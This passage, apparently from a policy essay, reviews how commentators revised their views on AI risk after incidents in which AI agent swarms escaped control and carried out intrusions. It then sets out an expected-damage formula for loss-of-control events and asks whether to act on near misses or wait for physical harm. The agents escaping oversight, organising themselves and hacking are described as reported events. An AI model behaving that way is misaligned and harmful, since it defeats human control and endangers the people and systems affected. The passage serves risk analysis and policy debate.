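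*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes the clearest change of mind. Its author previously had a p(doom) of 5 to 15%, admittedly based on "emotional vibes", and thought it ridiculous that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory evaluation. After the intrusion, the author regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, but thinks a sufficient response is probably more likely than not. The essay gives no new percentage. The author seems to have changed their mind about both how agents behave and how much time is left, having previously expected politicians to have five to ten years to react.

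Gans gave no number either. He had wanted to wait for evidence, partly because he expected dangerous AI to be very productive too and didn't want to stop its development because of an explanation alone. Christiano's use of "now" in September suggests that he too had become more worried, although the intrusions may not have been the reason.

Others changed their views only in part or not at all. 80,000 Hours has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and treats the incidents as confirming that view. *Against Moloch 38*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, supports changing views in response to how the agents organised themselves, which was new, but not in response to their hacking skills, which were already well known. Kapoor and Narayanan kept their overall view of AI as a normal technology.

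Nearly all of these reactions concern the formula's term for how often people lose control of AI systems. The intrusions gave good reason to raise that number. They provided much less information about the chance that an AI system gains physical reach, for which the illustrative values differ by a factor of 500.

### Acting before or after physical harm

Governments and companies can act without agreeing on a probability, but they have to decide what evidence to wait for. They can wait until an AI failure has caused serious physical harm, or they can act on near misses, knowing that most of these would not have led to such harm.

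The formula roughly estimates how much it is worth paying to prevent one loss of control. The last column values each death at $10 million, the figure used in the Manifold market.

| Chance of gaining enough reach | Chance that one loss of control becomes a catastrophe | Expected damage, if a catastrophe costs $100 billion | Expected damage, if it kills a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
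| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 0.05 | 1 in 200 | $500 million | $50 billion |

Even with the highest value for reach, 199 of every 200 losses of control would not lead to a physical catastrophe. Cheap precautions are still worthwhile. Running monitors that a company already owns, or sending a few outside investigators to its offices for a week, should cost less than $1 million per incident, and preventing even one more loss of control would justify that cost.

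An industry-wide slowdown is much harder to judge. It would cost many billions of dollars and delay any benefits of the technology. Gans quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths. With a reach of 0.05, a slowdown that prevented all ten losses of control in a year would be worth up to $5 billion for the cheaper kind of catastrophe, and up to $500 billion for one that killed a million people. With a reach of 0.0001, even the second figure would be only $1 billion. People who disagree about a slowdown may therefore agree about every incident so far and differ only on the chance that an agent gains physical reach.

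A false alarm also does more harm if the response can't be undone. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, Cuthbertson (2025) recalls the night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't trust the computer and broke protocol by not reporting an attack. Acting on that warning could have started a nuclear war. Pausing a training run for a month after an ambiguous alert costs money, but the company can restart it.

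Some people have already called for action without waiting for a physical disaster. *What are the top threats posed by AI* (ABC11, 2026) reports that in September leading AI executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, issued statements calling for slower development. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The historian Ferguson distrusts such sudden agreement. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), he argues that by the time everyone is talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision has usually gone to zero, and he calls the push for a slower pace nonrational. Hurried decisions can be bad, which is a good reason to agree in advance on what a given type of near miss should trigger.

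Waiting for physical harm before acting would carry fairly little risk if small disasters reliably came first. If AI accidents that killed 50 people were twenty times as common as catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe coming before any such accident would be about 1 in 21. Waiting would also mean accepting the deaths in the smaller accident. Mario Herger, a technology researcher whom Cuthbertson interviewed, has predicted that nobody will take AI safety seriously until an attack kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, hopes that recording smaller incidents will let society learn without such an event.

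Even a clear warning wouldn't reduce the risk immediately. Passing a law, replacing old controllers, or building spare transformers can take years. If the world took three years to respond to its first serious accident, and the yearly rate of catastrophes was already 0.05, there would be about a 14% chance of a catastrophe during those three years. At a yearly rate of 0.001, the chance would be about 0.3%. If we wait for such an accident before acting, we might not know which of these rates we face until the three years have begun.
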